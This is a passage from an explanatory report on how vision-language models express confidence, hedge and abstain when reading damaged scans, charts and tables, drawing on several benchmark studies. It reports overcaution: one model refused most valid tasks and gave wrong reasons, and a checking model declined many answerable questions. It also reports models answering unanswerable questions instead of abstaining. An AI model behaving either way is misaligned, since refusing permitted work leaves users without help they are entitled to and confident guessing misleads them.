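On a ten-point scale, a pair score of 0.059 means a planted error lowered the model's confidence by about half a point. Training didn't make this drop larger, and the slightly smaller drop in the 4B model could be chance. After training, the 4B model's self score is indistinguishable from zero, while the 8B model's is slightly but reliably negative, so hiding the 8B model's reasoning made that model a little more confident.

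Yang and colleagues also measured a model's confidence just before it wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", and again after the sentence that followed. They found no consistent drop. This is weaker evidence than the planted errors provide, because rechecking can also confirm a reading, and confidence should then rise.

There are several good arguments for judging confidence by outcomes. A user who wants to know which cells to check needs low scores on the wrong ones, however the model arrived at those scores. VL-Calibration improved this on its benchmarks. Hiding the written reasoning also leaves the image and the answer available, so the model may be judging the answer directly from the image, which is a sensible way to check it. The planted errors were small, typically changing fewer than 2% of the words. A second model asked to pick the flawed version chose correctly in only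 72 to 76% of cases, so even a careful reader might miss some of them.

The trained score does respond to the image in at least one way. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.834 to 0.218, while the original model's fell only from 0.926 to 0.698. But a missing image is much easier to notice than a 5 that looks like an 8, and the test with planted errors is closer to the second task.

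VL-Calibration's large gains on mathematics problems don't carry over reliably even to other visual questions. Yang and colleagues also tested it on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and on MM-Vet, which tests a mix of visual skills. It worsened the 4B model's ECE from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA and from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet. It improved the 8B model's ECE on both sets, but not its AUROC. The 8B model's response to planted errors on GQA fell from 0.145 to 0.011.

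If a model's confidence score mostly reflects how often it is right on a familiar type of problem, the score should become misleading when that rate changes, for example when an office replaces clean scans with faxes. This gives even someone interested only in outcomes a reason to care about Trajectory-Grounding Scores. But nobody has yet shown that models with higher Trajectory-Grounding Scores handle such a change better, so measuring calibration on the documents in question remains the more direct test.

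### Charts, tables and scanned records

There are fewer calibration results for documents, but some cover material similar to the sales report. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of measuring confidence with five open models. The table shows four of the methods on two of the test sets, one of financial charts (FinChart-Bench) and one of English financial documents (from MME-Finance).

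| Method | Charts: ECE | Charts: AUROC | Documents: ECE | Documents: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Probing | 0.348 | 0.576 | 0.491 | 0.623 |
| P(True) | 0.285 | 0.650 | 0.325 | 0.737 |
| InternalInspector | 0.043 | 0.621 | 0.124 | 0.589 |
| BICR | 0.149 | 0.590 | 0.138 | 0.619 |

Self-Probing prompts the model to assess its own answer, and 93.8% of the wrong answers about charts got a confidence above 0.8. P(True) also has the model judge whether the answer is correct, but takes the probability it assigns to "true" as the confidence. InternalInspector and BICR are probes that estimate confidence from the model's activations. BICR also learns from how the activations differ between the real image and a blank one.

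The probes were trained only on photographs, so their results on charts show what carries over. Calibration carried over to a useful extent, and InternalInspector's calibration error on charts was low, at 0.043. The probes were only modestly good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and on documents both did worse than P(True). InternalInspector's scores on charts resemble those of the model that always gives 90%, though to a lesser degree, because they match accuracy well on average but are much less informative about any one answer.

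Khanmohammadi and colleagues consider calibration more important than ranking, because a cut-off of 0.8 keeps errors at a known rate only if answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. A developer with enough labelled charts can instead choose a cut-off by trial, which requires only a good ranking. The best methods reached an AUROC of almost 0.80 on reading printed text, but most were near 0.5 on true-or-false questions, where a guess and a reading can easily give the same answer.

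For printed text, internal confidence still seems slightly more reliable than stated confidence. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about text in documents, charts, street scenes and videos, and used each kind of confidence to decide whether to accept the answer. Over four test sets, average token probability led to the right decision 66.9% of the time, against 60.4% for the model's own rating from 1 to 5. On the set of charts, maps and web pages, the two were almost equal, at 66.7% and 65.4%. This is a much smaller gap than Ferdous found on photographs of food.

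The best result on scanned pages comes from a model trained for one kind of record. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 130,000 pages of handwritten registers. They used the lowest token probability in each field, such as a plot number, as its confidence score. The AUROC for individual fields was between 0.92 and 0.97, even though the test pages came from villages not in the training data.

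The resulting confidence figure depends on how a developer combines the token probabilities. For the smudged cell in the sales report, a model might write 2,784 one digit at a time, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 and 0.99.

| Way of combining them | Internal confidence |
|---|---|
| First digit only | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.84 |
| Lowest | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.39 |

The first digit's probability doesn't reflect the problem, and the average reflects little of it. Munim and colleagues found the same pattern in real records. For whole index pages, the lowest probability had an AUROC of 0.946 and the product 0.949. The average was slightly worse at 0.927, and the first token was close to chance at 0.525. Ferdous's average worked well on the names of dishes, but the lowest probability or the product is a better choice for a number, where a single digit can be wrong.

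These results may not apply to a general assistant. Munim and colleagues' model was trained on tens of thousands of pages with the same layout and similar handwriting, and they didn't test the confidence of the commercial models they used for comparison. The minimum probability will also be low only if the model spreads its probability across several digits when one is unclear. If a printer or scanner has changed a 6 to an 8 and the model gives the 8 a probability of 0.99, every row of the table above will look safe.

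Reliability varied from place to place, even for similar records. When every field on an index page had a confidence of at least 0.99, the whole page was correct 99.3% of the time on average, but the figure was below 99% in 5 of the 15 test villages. A developer adding scans from a new office should therefore measure accuracy on a sample from that office. The sample needs to contain enough errors to estimate AUROC precisely. At 95% accuracy, 200 checked readings will include only about ten errors, which is too few.

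## Hedging: putting doubt into words

Even when a developer has a good measure of how likely a reading is to be wrong, the assistant has to put that doubt into its reply. A hedge gives an answer, unlike an abstention such as "I can't read that cell," and ideally shows the user which part may be wrong and by how much. An example of a hedge is "South's second-quarter revenue was $2,754,000 or $2,784,000."

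ChatGPT has a general disclaimer that asks users to check important facts, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public guide to how its models should behave, describes it as independent of the model's responses. Because the disclaimer applies equally to a clearly printed number and a guess, users can't tell from it which one to check. An assistant that ends every reply with "please verify this" creates the same problem.

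Rounding works as a hedge for some readings, such as "about 42,000" for the East bar, where the true value is probably close to that. It doesn't suit the smudged cell in South's row. "About 2,750" suggests a small margin, but the printed number could be 2,784, and rounding also discards the legible final 4. Without the "about", 2,750 looks like a figure copied from the page.

### What a useful hedge contains

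Suppose the smudge leaves traces of the third digit that could be a 5 or an 8. Here are a vague and a specific reply to each of three questions about the sales report.

| Question | Vague hedge | Specific hedge |
|---|---|---|
| South's revenue, second quarter | "It appears to be around $2.75 million, but image quality may affect accuracy." | "$2,754,000 or $2,784,000. A smudge covers part of the third digit, which looks like a 5 or an 8." |
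| Units sold in East | "I believe East sold 42,300 units, though I could be mistaken." | "About 42,000, give or take 1,000. The bar has no printed value, so I estimated it from the axis." |
| North's revenue, first quarter | "North's revenue may have been $1.85 million." | "The table has $1,850,000 and the sentence below it has $1,580,000. Both are easy to read, so at least one is wrong." |

Naming the doubtful item saves the user work. If someone asks for all twelve figures in a table and one digit is unclear, they need to check only that digit, but a vague warning would make them check the whole page.

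Users who know the cause of the doubt can work out what to do next. A closer photograph might make South's digit clear, but users need the data behind the chart to get a number for the East bar. For North, it's best to ask whoever wrote the report.

Giving both readings lets the user work out whether the doubt matters. Both 2,754 and 2,784 put South above $2.7 million, but only 2,784 would meet a target of $2.77 million. The user can also check the readings against other evidence. The printed column total of 9,310 from the earlier example fits 2,754, whereas 2,784 would require 9,340.

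But a list of alternatives can itself be overconfident, since "a 5 or an 8" rules out eight other digits. Models have a poor record here, as the overly narrow ranges in Borszukovszki and colleagues' counting tasks showed. A developer who can see the token probabilities could choose the list by a rule instead, adding digits from the most likely down until their probabilities reach a target such as 0.9. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.40, 5 a probability of 0.38 and 3 a probability of 0.14, then

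0.40 + 0.38 = 0.78, and 0.78 + 0.14 = 0.92

so the reply should mention all three. The list will contain the right digit about 90% of the time only if the probabilities are calibrated on scans with similar damage. The sum also assumes that the model writes one digit per token. And if the smudge hides the digit completely, the assistant has no grounds for preferring any digit from the image and should give the full range, 2,704 to 2,794.

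### When the user wants one number

A user filling in a spreadsheet cell needs one value and may not want a discussion. If one reading is clearly more likely, the assistant can put it first: "2,754. The third digit is smudged, and 2,784 is also possible." The user gets a number to paste, and the warning takes a few seconds to read.

If the two readings are about equally likely and the spreadsheet is meant to record what the page contains, it's better to leave the cell empty and put both readings in a comment than to enter the midpoint, 2,769. If one of the two readings is right, the midpoint is off by no more than 15, which might be fine for a rough forecast, but it is certainly not the number on the page. Anyone who later compared the spreadsheet with the report would find a figure that matches neither reading.

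If a program accepts only an integer, the assistant can't add a comment about its doubt. The developer can add fields for alternative readings and causes of doubt. Without them, the assistant might not mention its doubt. OpenAI tells its models to follow the instructions without comment when a program will consume the output of a text transformation, such as a translation. Reading a scan isn't quite the same task, but a model might well treat it the same way.

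### How human transcribers mark doubt

Scholars who publish damaged texts mark the exact letters they are unsure of. A meeting at Leiden in 1931 led to a common set of signs for papyri and inscriptions, now known as the Leiden conventions. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a consortium that maintains a standard for digital editions, offers searchable tags for a similar purpose. This is how the third digit in South's cell would look in each system.

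| What the transcriber finds | Leiden conventions | TEI tag | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that fit a 5 but could be another digit | A dot under the 5 | `unclear` | "The third digit looks like a 5, but it's damaged." |
| No traces, but the column total implies a 5 | The 5 in square brackets | `supplied` | "The third digit is missing. The total implies a 5." |
| No traces and no way to work it out | A dot in square brackets | `gap` | "One digit is missing." |

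TEI tags also let an editor record why a passage is unclear, rate the certainty of a reading as high, medium or low, and state how many characters a gap covers. An editor who can't decide between a 5 and an 8 can tag both as alternatives.

The difference between the dot and the brackets is the most useful thing for an assistant to borrow. A dotted 5 is a doubtful reading of the ink, while a bracketed 5 is the editor's inference. Someone checking whether a column adds up needs to know which they have. Stating how many characters are missing is also useful, especially for numbers, because one more missing digit makes the value about ten times larger.

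The signs would confuse most people. A reader could mistake a dot under a digit for a speck of dirt, and a spreadsheet may treat a number with brackets inside it as text and leave it out of the total. An assistant can state the doubt in a plain sentence for the user and keep the tags in the file for software and specialists.

None of this helps if a model has a mark for illegible text but writes plausible words instead, as most models did for one damaged area in the Uruguayan archive.

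### How people respond to hedges

In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

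The first-person form may work better because it shows that the doubt is the assistant's own, whereas "it's not clear" could mean that doctors disagree. An assistant reading a scan should make the same distinction. "I can't tell whether this is a 5 or an 8" is right for South. For North, "I'm not sure" would mislead, because the assistant can read both figures and the contradiction is in the report.

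A much larger experiment found only small effects on people's impressions. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, and others also saw one of five additions:

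- a label of high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, with wording that expressed confidence or doubt

Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Across the four versions that expressed a level of confidence, ratings averaged 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence signal affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. Taken literally, a drop in confidence from 85% to 30% raises the chance of an error from 15% to 70%, but ratings fell by only 0.15 points. Warren and colleagues found no sign that this drop in ratings depended on which of the four versions people saw.

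These ratings measure impressions, and participants didn't have to act on the answer, so the effect on reliance could be larger or smaller. The hedges were also vague. The one for the physics problem warned of possible "disagreement in the math world", which gives a reader nothing to check and isn't very believable for a formula taught in schools. None of the five additions identified a doubtful part of the answer the way "the third digit is a 5 or an 8" does.

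Another problem is that people disagree about what percentages mean. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, most of whom preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview. For the sales table, "85% confident" could mean that there is a 15% chance of at least one error, or that about two of the twelve cells are wrong.

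In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by the same researchers, asking for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, while looking for more information online was among the most common. An assistant that waits for the user to ask about its doubts will therefore seldom mention them.

A long explanation of a doubtful reading could lead users to rely on it even when it is wrong. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. This favours a short hedge that shows the conflicting values side by side, rather than a paragraph about how the assistant interpreted a smudge.

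### Users who can't see the image

Many blind users can't look at a smudge and judge it for themselves, as a sighted user can. They use assistants to read medicine labels and charts, where a "6mg" misread as "8mg" sounds just as plausible. To check a reading, some take another photograph, try a second app or ask a sighted person, all of which takes time.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that does part of this checking automatically. It has three models describe the same image three times each, then compares the nine descriptions fact by fact. It can list all nine, merge them into one description that includes the variants ("the chair is red, pink, or magenta"), or summarise where they agree and differ.

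The researchers tested the tool with 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions. With both the merged description and the summary, participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description. They also rated the descriptions as less reliable. Fourteen of the 15 preferred seeing variations, and 11 liked the summary best.

The exact multiple is uncertain because there were so few participants, but of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a hedge that names its alternatives. For South's cell, the summary might read: "Five readings give 2,754, three give 2,784 and one gives 2,734. The other digits are the same in all nine." The counts aren't probabilities, and as with repeated chart readings, agreement is only weak evidence that a value is right. Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because many commercial models don't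 provide token probabilities, and partly because a single score can't separate the reliable claims in a long description from the unreliable ones. For example, a model may correctly identify a bar chart but misread the highest price in it.

A blind user also needs a different next step after a hedge, because they can't act on "Please check the smudged cell." The assistant could suggest taking a closer photograph, offer to compare the two readings with the column total, or ask whether the report also exists as a spreadsheet.

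### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge its uncertainty when relevant and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Needless doubt is therefore a fault, as is false certainty. If the assistant adds "I may be misreading this" to a clearly legible 1,850, it understates what it knows. Anthropic also considers deliberately vague answers dishonest when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. The document's discussion of honesty has no rules about percentages or rounding.

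OpenAI's rules are more specific. As a rule of thumb, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. This matters more when the model is less sure or a wrong answer could cause more harm. By default, the model should use everyday wording such as "I think" or "it might be", and give percentages or confidence intervals only if the user or developer asks for them. For uncertain quantities, it should use round numbers and words like "about", and it can give a range. When a significant part of the answer is in doubt, it can add a qualifier near that part or at the end.

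The advice on percentages fits the confusion that Warren and colleagues found in their interviews. The advice on numbers suits the East bar but would be harmful for South's cell, where three of the four digits are certain.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A reply that names two alternatives doesn't fit neatly into this order. If the page has 2,784 and the assistant writes "2,754, or possibly 2,784", its first choice is wrong, but the reply still includes the right number.

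Two examples in OpenAI's *Model Spec* involve poor images. In the first, a user shows a blurry pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. In the approved reply, the assistant says it can't quite make out the label and asks for the name of the drug. OpenAI rejects "I can't answer that", which gives the user no way forward. It also rejects "It looks like ibuprofen", so "looks like" doesn't excuse a guess about medicine. In the second example, glare hides a printed paragraph, and in the approved reply the assistant mentions the glare and asks the user to move the page or read the paragraph aloud.

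These rules come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The announcement lists no change to the rules on uncertainty, though it mentions other small edits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a target for its models and doesn't claim they already meet it.

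Both companies' norms also depend on the model tending to be less confident when it is wrong. A model that assigns high confidence to a misread digit can report that confidence accurately and still mislead the user.

### The case against frequent hedging

If an assistant hedges on everything, users may stop reading the hedges or find the answers useless. OpenAI says it changed GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 in response to user feedback, cutting unnecessary caveats and dead ends that interrupt a conversation. This feedback shows that caveats annoy people, but OpenAI gives no figures, and people can be annoyed by a warning they need.

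Hedges can also make people doubt correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Marking exactly which part is in doubt doesn't solve this problem, since some of the marked parts will be correct.

There is less evidence that people learn to ignore hedges. Warren and colleagues found small effects, but each participant saw only one screenshot, so fatigue can't explain them. A test of fatigue would have to follow the same people over many replies and check whether they act on later hedges as often as they did on the first ones.

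Still, people might understandably tune out hedges that rarely point to an error. Suppose an assistant reads 100 table cells and gets 10 wrong. If it hedges on 60 cells, including 9 of the wrong ones, only 15% of its hedges point to an error. If it hedges on 15 cells, including 8 of the wrong ones, 53% do. The second assistant misses one more error but gives the user 45 fewer cells to check, and the user soon learns that its warnings are worth following.

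OpenAI's examples discourage needless hedges, even in correct answers. When a user asks for a well-known code that the model has memorised, a correct reply that begins "If I remember correctly" counts as having minor issues. OpenAI marks down a hedge more heavily when it replaces a useful answer. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, a reply that it's hard to say and all just speculation is a violation. The approved reply gives the reported reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed them.

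The layout of a reply can also reduce how much hedging the reader has to get through. If three cells in a long table are doubtful, the assistant can mark them, explain them in one note underneath, and leave the other values without caveats.

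## When to answer, hedge or abstain

An assistant that reads 2,784 in the smudged cell for South can give the number, give it with a warning, or decline to give it. The best choice depends on how likely the reading is to be right and how much a wrong number would harm the user.

### The cost rule

Give a right answer a value of 1, a wrong answer a value of −c and an abstention a value of 0. If the reading has a probability p of being right, a plain answer is worth, on average,

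p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c is 1 and the assistant should answer whenever p is above 0.5. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, which might be true of a figure for a tax return, p has to be above 0.9.

A hedge adds a third option. Suppose it leads the user to check the answer, which costs k, and that checking lowers the harm of an error from c to h. Some harm remains because the check can miss the error. A hedged answer is then worth

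p − h(1 − p) − k

The choice depends on p, the probability that the assistant read the image correctly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. A wrong answer loses c points if stated plainly and h points if hedged, and every hedged answer loses a further k points, whether right or wrong. On average, hedging then scores higher than abstaining when p > (h + k) ÷ (1 + h), and a plain answer scores higher than a hedged one when p > 1 − k ÷ (c − h). With c = 9, h = 1 and k = 0.2, abstaining is best when p is below 0.6, hedging is best between 0.6 and 0.975, and a plain answer is best above 0.975.

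| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Abstention | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −4.0 | −0.20 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.80 | −1.0 | 0.40 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0 | Answer plainly |

Anything that makes checking easier widens the range in which a hedge is best. If the assistant draws a box around the cell, the user no longer has to search the page, and k might fall to 0.05. The limits then move to about 0.525 and 0.994. If checking is hard enough, the range disappears. At k = 0.8 both limits are 0.9, so the assistant should either answer plainly or abstain. A blind user who would have to find a sighted person to look at the page may be close to that case.

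The rule also helps with less exact answers. In the earlier example, the model gave the 8 in 2,784 a probability of 0.40, which is too low even for a hedge. But the value almost certainly lies between 2,704 and 2,794. If a correct range is worth 0.6 to the user and this one has a 99% chance of being right, reporting it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.99 − 9 × 0.01, or about 0.5. The assistant does better by reporting the legible digits than by guessing or saying "I don't know".

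### When the premises fail

The calculation's main assumption is that the assistant knows p. On Ferdous's darkest photographs, a model that stated about 87% confidence was right 22% of the time. Under the rule, an assistant should hedge at 0.87, with an expected value of 0.54. The actual value is −0.76, so abstaining would have been better. Overconfidence is more harmful when stated confidence is close to 100%. A model that claims 99% confidence but is right 70% of the time will answer plainly, and the average value of its answers will be −2.

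The upper limit is also hard to test, because a sample of a few hundred readings contains too few errors to tell 97.5% accuracy from 99%.

The hedge only works if the user really checks. If a share u of users do, and the rest treat the hedged answer as a plain one, it is worth

p − (1 − p)(uh + (1 − u)c) − uk

When half of users check, the hedge beats abstaining only above 0.85, up from 0.6. When nobody checks, the hedge is equivalent to a plain answer and the limit is 0.9 again. The upper limit stays at 0.975 as long as anyone checks, because the hedge's benefit and drawback shrink together. An assistant whose users tend to ignore warnings should therefore abstain on more of its doubtful readings. The experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which stated confidence barely changed people's ratings, didn't measure checking, so it gives no value for u.

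Abstaining can be worth more or less than zero. If a missing number holds up the user's work, so that abstaining is worth −1, the confidence needed for a plain answer at c = 9 falls from 0.9 to 0.8. On the other hand, "the table stops at the third quarter" is useful because the user then knows to look for another document. The value of c also varies with the size of the error. Reading the East bar as 43 instead of 42 may do no harm, while missing "in thousands" could ruin a budget.

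### Coverage and risk

A developer who can't estimate the costs for every user can still choose a cut-off, below which the assistant abstains, and measure what it does:

coverage = answers given ÷ questions asked

risk = wrong answers ÷ answers given

Each cut-off gives one pair of numbers, and plotting these pairs for every cut-off produces the risk–coverage curve. Suppose a model reads 100 table cells and gets 10 wrong.

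| Cells answered, most confident first | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Value at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60% | 1.7% | 50 |
| 80 | 2 | 80% | 2.5% | 60 |
| 100 | 10 | 100% | 10% | 0 |

With a perfect ranking, the risk would be zero up to 90% coverage and then climb to 10%. If the model gave every cell the same score, the risk would stay at 10% whatever the coverage, and abstaining more would only reduce the number of answers.

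The best of these cut-offs is at 80 cells. Only 12 of the next 20 readings are right, and this 60% accuracy is well short of the 90% that the cost rule requires. The overall risk at full coverage does not show this, because 90% of all the answers are right. A developer should therefore check the accuracy of the answers just above the cut-off as well as the average.

### Questions with the evidence removed

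Confidence scores rank answers, but it takes a separate test to show whether a model notices that a question has no answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) treats these as two lines of research, one based on risk and coverage and the other on unanswerable questions.

Madhusudhan and colleagues built such a test, MM-AQA, in April 2026. It has 2,079 samples, of which 942 are unanswerable. About a quarter of the samples come from MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, and the rest from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents. To make the unanswerable samples, the researchers took answerable questions and removed or spoiled the information each one needed, using 22 kinds of change. For the MMMU questions, they masked, cropped, blurred or darkened the image, or rewrote the question so that the image no longer answered it. In the documents, they hid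 pages, erased or altered numbers, merged table columns, added contradictory notes, or changed the question to ask about a year the document didn't cover.

A changed question went into the set only if two vision-language models both labeled it unanswerable. People then reviewed a sample and confirmed 98% of its unanswerable labels. The two models came from the same families as the models under test, which probably made the test easier, because the check removed questions that both judged answerable.

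The models rarely abstained under ordinary prompts. On the unanswerable MMMU questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained 1.2% of the time, GPT-5 4.9% and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL 4.0%. On the documents, the rates were 17.0%, 2.0% and 3.6% respectively. Yet models from these families could evidently recognise many of the same questions as unanswerable when the researchers asked whether they could be answered.

### What warnings and a second model gain and cost

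The researchers then added a warning to the prompt. It claimed that the person asking would face prison and a fine for mistakes, and told the model to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. In another set-up, a second copy of the model checked each answer and could replace it with an abstention. The table gives results for the MMMU part, and the last row shows results without the warning. In each cell, the left number is the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly, and the right number is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

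| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 2.5-32B-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 60.7% / 1.2% | 68.3% / 4.9% | 50.0% / 4.0% |
| Strong warning | 59.7% / 41.7% | 61.8% / 37.2% | 47.3% / 18.2% |
| Second model checks | 38.2% / 82.9% | 53.6% / 61.7% | 36.0% / 56.2% |

The warning raised Claude's abstention rate by 40 points and lowered its accuracy by one point. Abstention rose even more on the documents, from 17.0% to 71.2%, while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 64.6%. GPT-5 lost more accuracy than Claude on the MMMU questions, dropping 6.5 points.

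The checking model caught far more unanswerable questions, but with Claude it also declined about half of the answerable ones. Compared with the ordinary prompt, Claude's right answers fell by about 22 points and its wrong answers by about 27, so more than half of the lost answers would probably have been wrong. On the answerable questions alone, checking scores better than the ordinary prompt when c, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one, is above about 0.8.

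Some of this caution came from the prompt, which told the checker to look for flaws and that a wrong approval is worse than abstaining. This amounts to setting a high c. Letting the two copies exchange up to three rounds of feedback didn't help much. GPT-5 recovered some accuracy, from 53.6% to 59.1%, but its abstention rate fell from 61.7% to 45.8%.

A single prompt telling Claude to identify what evidence was present and what was missing before answering did better than either on the MMMU questions. Claude got 64.3% of the answerable questions right and abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable ones. On the documents, the same prompt lowered its accuracy by about 21 points. No set-up exceeded 65% on both measures, either on the MMMU questions or on the documents.

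The researchers also asked Claude to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and counted low ratings as abstentions. Their published rates imply the following points on the risk–coverage curve, where any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong.

| Ratings counted as abstentions | MMMU: coverage | MMMU: risk | Documents: coverage | Documents: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 66% | 87.1% | 58% |
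| 1 or 2 | 92.0% | 65% | 79.0% | 54% |
| 1 to 3 | 83.7% | 63% | 73.1% | 51% |
| 1 to 4 | 54.8% | 53% | 54.8% | 40% |

The ratings were more informative on the documents, where the risk fell by 18 points, compared with 13 on the MMMU questions. But even among the document answers that Claude rated 5, 40% were wrong. With the penalties used above, hedging on those answers would only just break even.

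These risks are high partly because nearly half the questions are unanswerable. If only one document question in 20 were unanswerable, the same behaviour at the strictest cut-off would give a risk of about 27%. A developer can't apply a benchmark's risk figure to real use without adjusting for how often users ask questions that the page doesn't answer.

### Which gaps models notice

How often Claude abstained also depended on what the researchers had changed. These results are for Claude alone, with the strong warning and step-by-step reasoning.

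| Part | Change | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evidence removed, for example by hiding pages | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or tables corrupted | 71.4% |
| Documents | Answer outside what the document covers | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory note added | 37.6% |
| MMMU | Question rewritten to need information that isn't there | 78.5% |
| MMMU | Several answers made defensible | 45.8% |
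| MMMU | Image blurred, darkened or partly blocked | 43.3% |
| MMMU | Image masked or cropped | 26.2% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how obvious the problem is in the input. A missing page leaves the model nothing to work with, so it can detect the gap before it begins to form an answer. With a damaged table, the model still has numbers to calculate with, and with a contradictory note, it still has a complete document that it can try to reconcile with the note. In the sales report, West's fourth quarter has no column at all, while the smudged cell for South still has three digits, so the model may guess the fourth digit.

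The masked and cropped images fit this explanation only if "absent" means visibly absent. The masks hid at least 70% of an image in one version, yet Claude abstained less often than when the whole image was dark or blurred. The researchers suggest that the surviving fragments and the intact question made Claude more likely to answer, whereas heavy blur is a sign that the image is unusable.

The low score for contradictory notes may overstate the problem. The original, correct evidence was still legible in the document, so it may have been reasonable for a model to trust a table over a stray note. The best reply would report the conflict, as with North's two revenue figures, but the test credits only abstention. Altered numbers raise a similar doubt, because no reader can detect a changed digit from the page if it looks as sharp as its neighbours, as the Xerox fault showed.

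### Invalid tasks in VeriOCRBench

A larger comparison, from September 2026, concentrates on images with text. Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Blind Compliance*, present VeriOCRBench, which gives a model an image, a statement from the user and a question that takes some reasoning. Of its 1,800 tasks, 1,600 are invalid, with 200 of each of these types:

- blurred or otherwise degraded text
- hidden text
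- a false description of what kind of image it is
- a reference to something that isn't in the image
- a false value for something that is
- a vague reference, such as "the date" on a page with several
- a premise that contradicts a visible relation, such as a ranking
- a missing unit, scale or other necessary fact

The other 200 tasks are valid and are used to measure how often a model refuses for no good reason. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models with an ordinary prompt, and again with an instruction to check, before answering, that the task could be completed. The table shows five of the models.

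| Model | Invalid tasks caught, ordinary prompt | Invalid tasks caught, told to verify | Caught for the right reason, told to verify | Valid tasks refused, told to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 84.4% | 76.9% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.1% | 85.4% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4% | 61.5% | 7.3% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no thinking | 25.3% | 96.3% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
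| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.8% | 89.1% | 80.5% | 14.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused valid tasks more often than it caught invalid ones, so the instruction had mostly made it refuse more often. The reasons it gave were also nearly always wrong, so a user may rescan a clear page when the real problem is a missing unit.

It did much better with a milder instruction to verify only if needed, catching 81.3% of the invalid tasks and refusing 19.5% of the valid ones. For GPT-4o, the milder wording lowered false refusals from 15.5% to 2.5%, but also lowered the catch rate from 81.3% to 61.3%. A developer can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

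The catch rates may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o graded the replies, and in a sample of 286 it counted 136 as rejecting or correcting the task, while human graders counted 101.

Under the ordinary prompt, 14 of the 15 models in VeriOCRBench caught degraded text more often than hidden text, which complicates the idea that models notice absent evidence more easily than degraded evidence. GPT-5 caught 38.5% of the degraded cases and 5.0% of the hidden ones. This agrees with the results for masked images in MM-AQA. Blur is easy to see, whereas a page with a covered number can look complete apart from one patch.

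Vague references were the hardest for the models to catch. Under the ordinary prompt, ten of the models never objected to a vague reference, and only one model objected more than 10% of the time. If someone asks for "the revenue" from the sales report, the assistant will probably give the figure from one of the twelve cells without asking which region or quarter they meant.

### Scoring valid and invalid versions together

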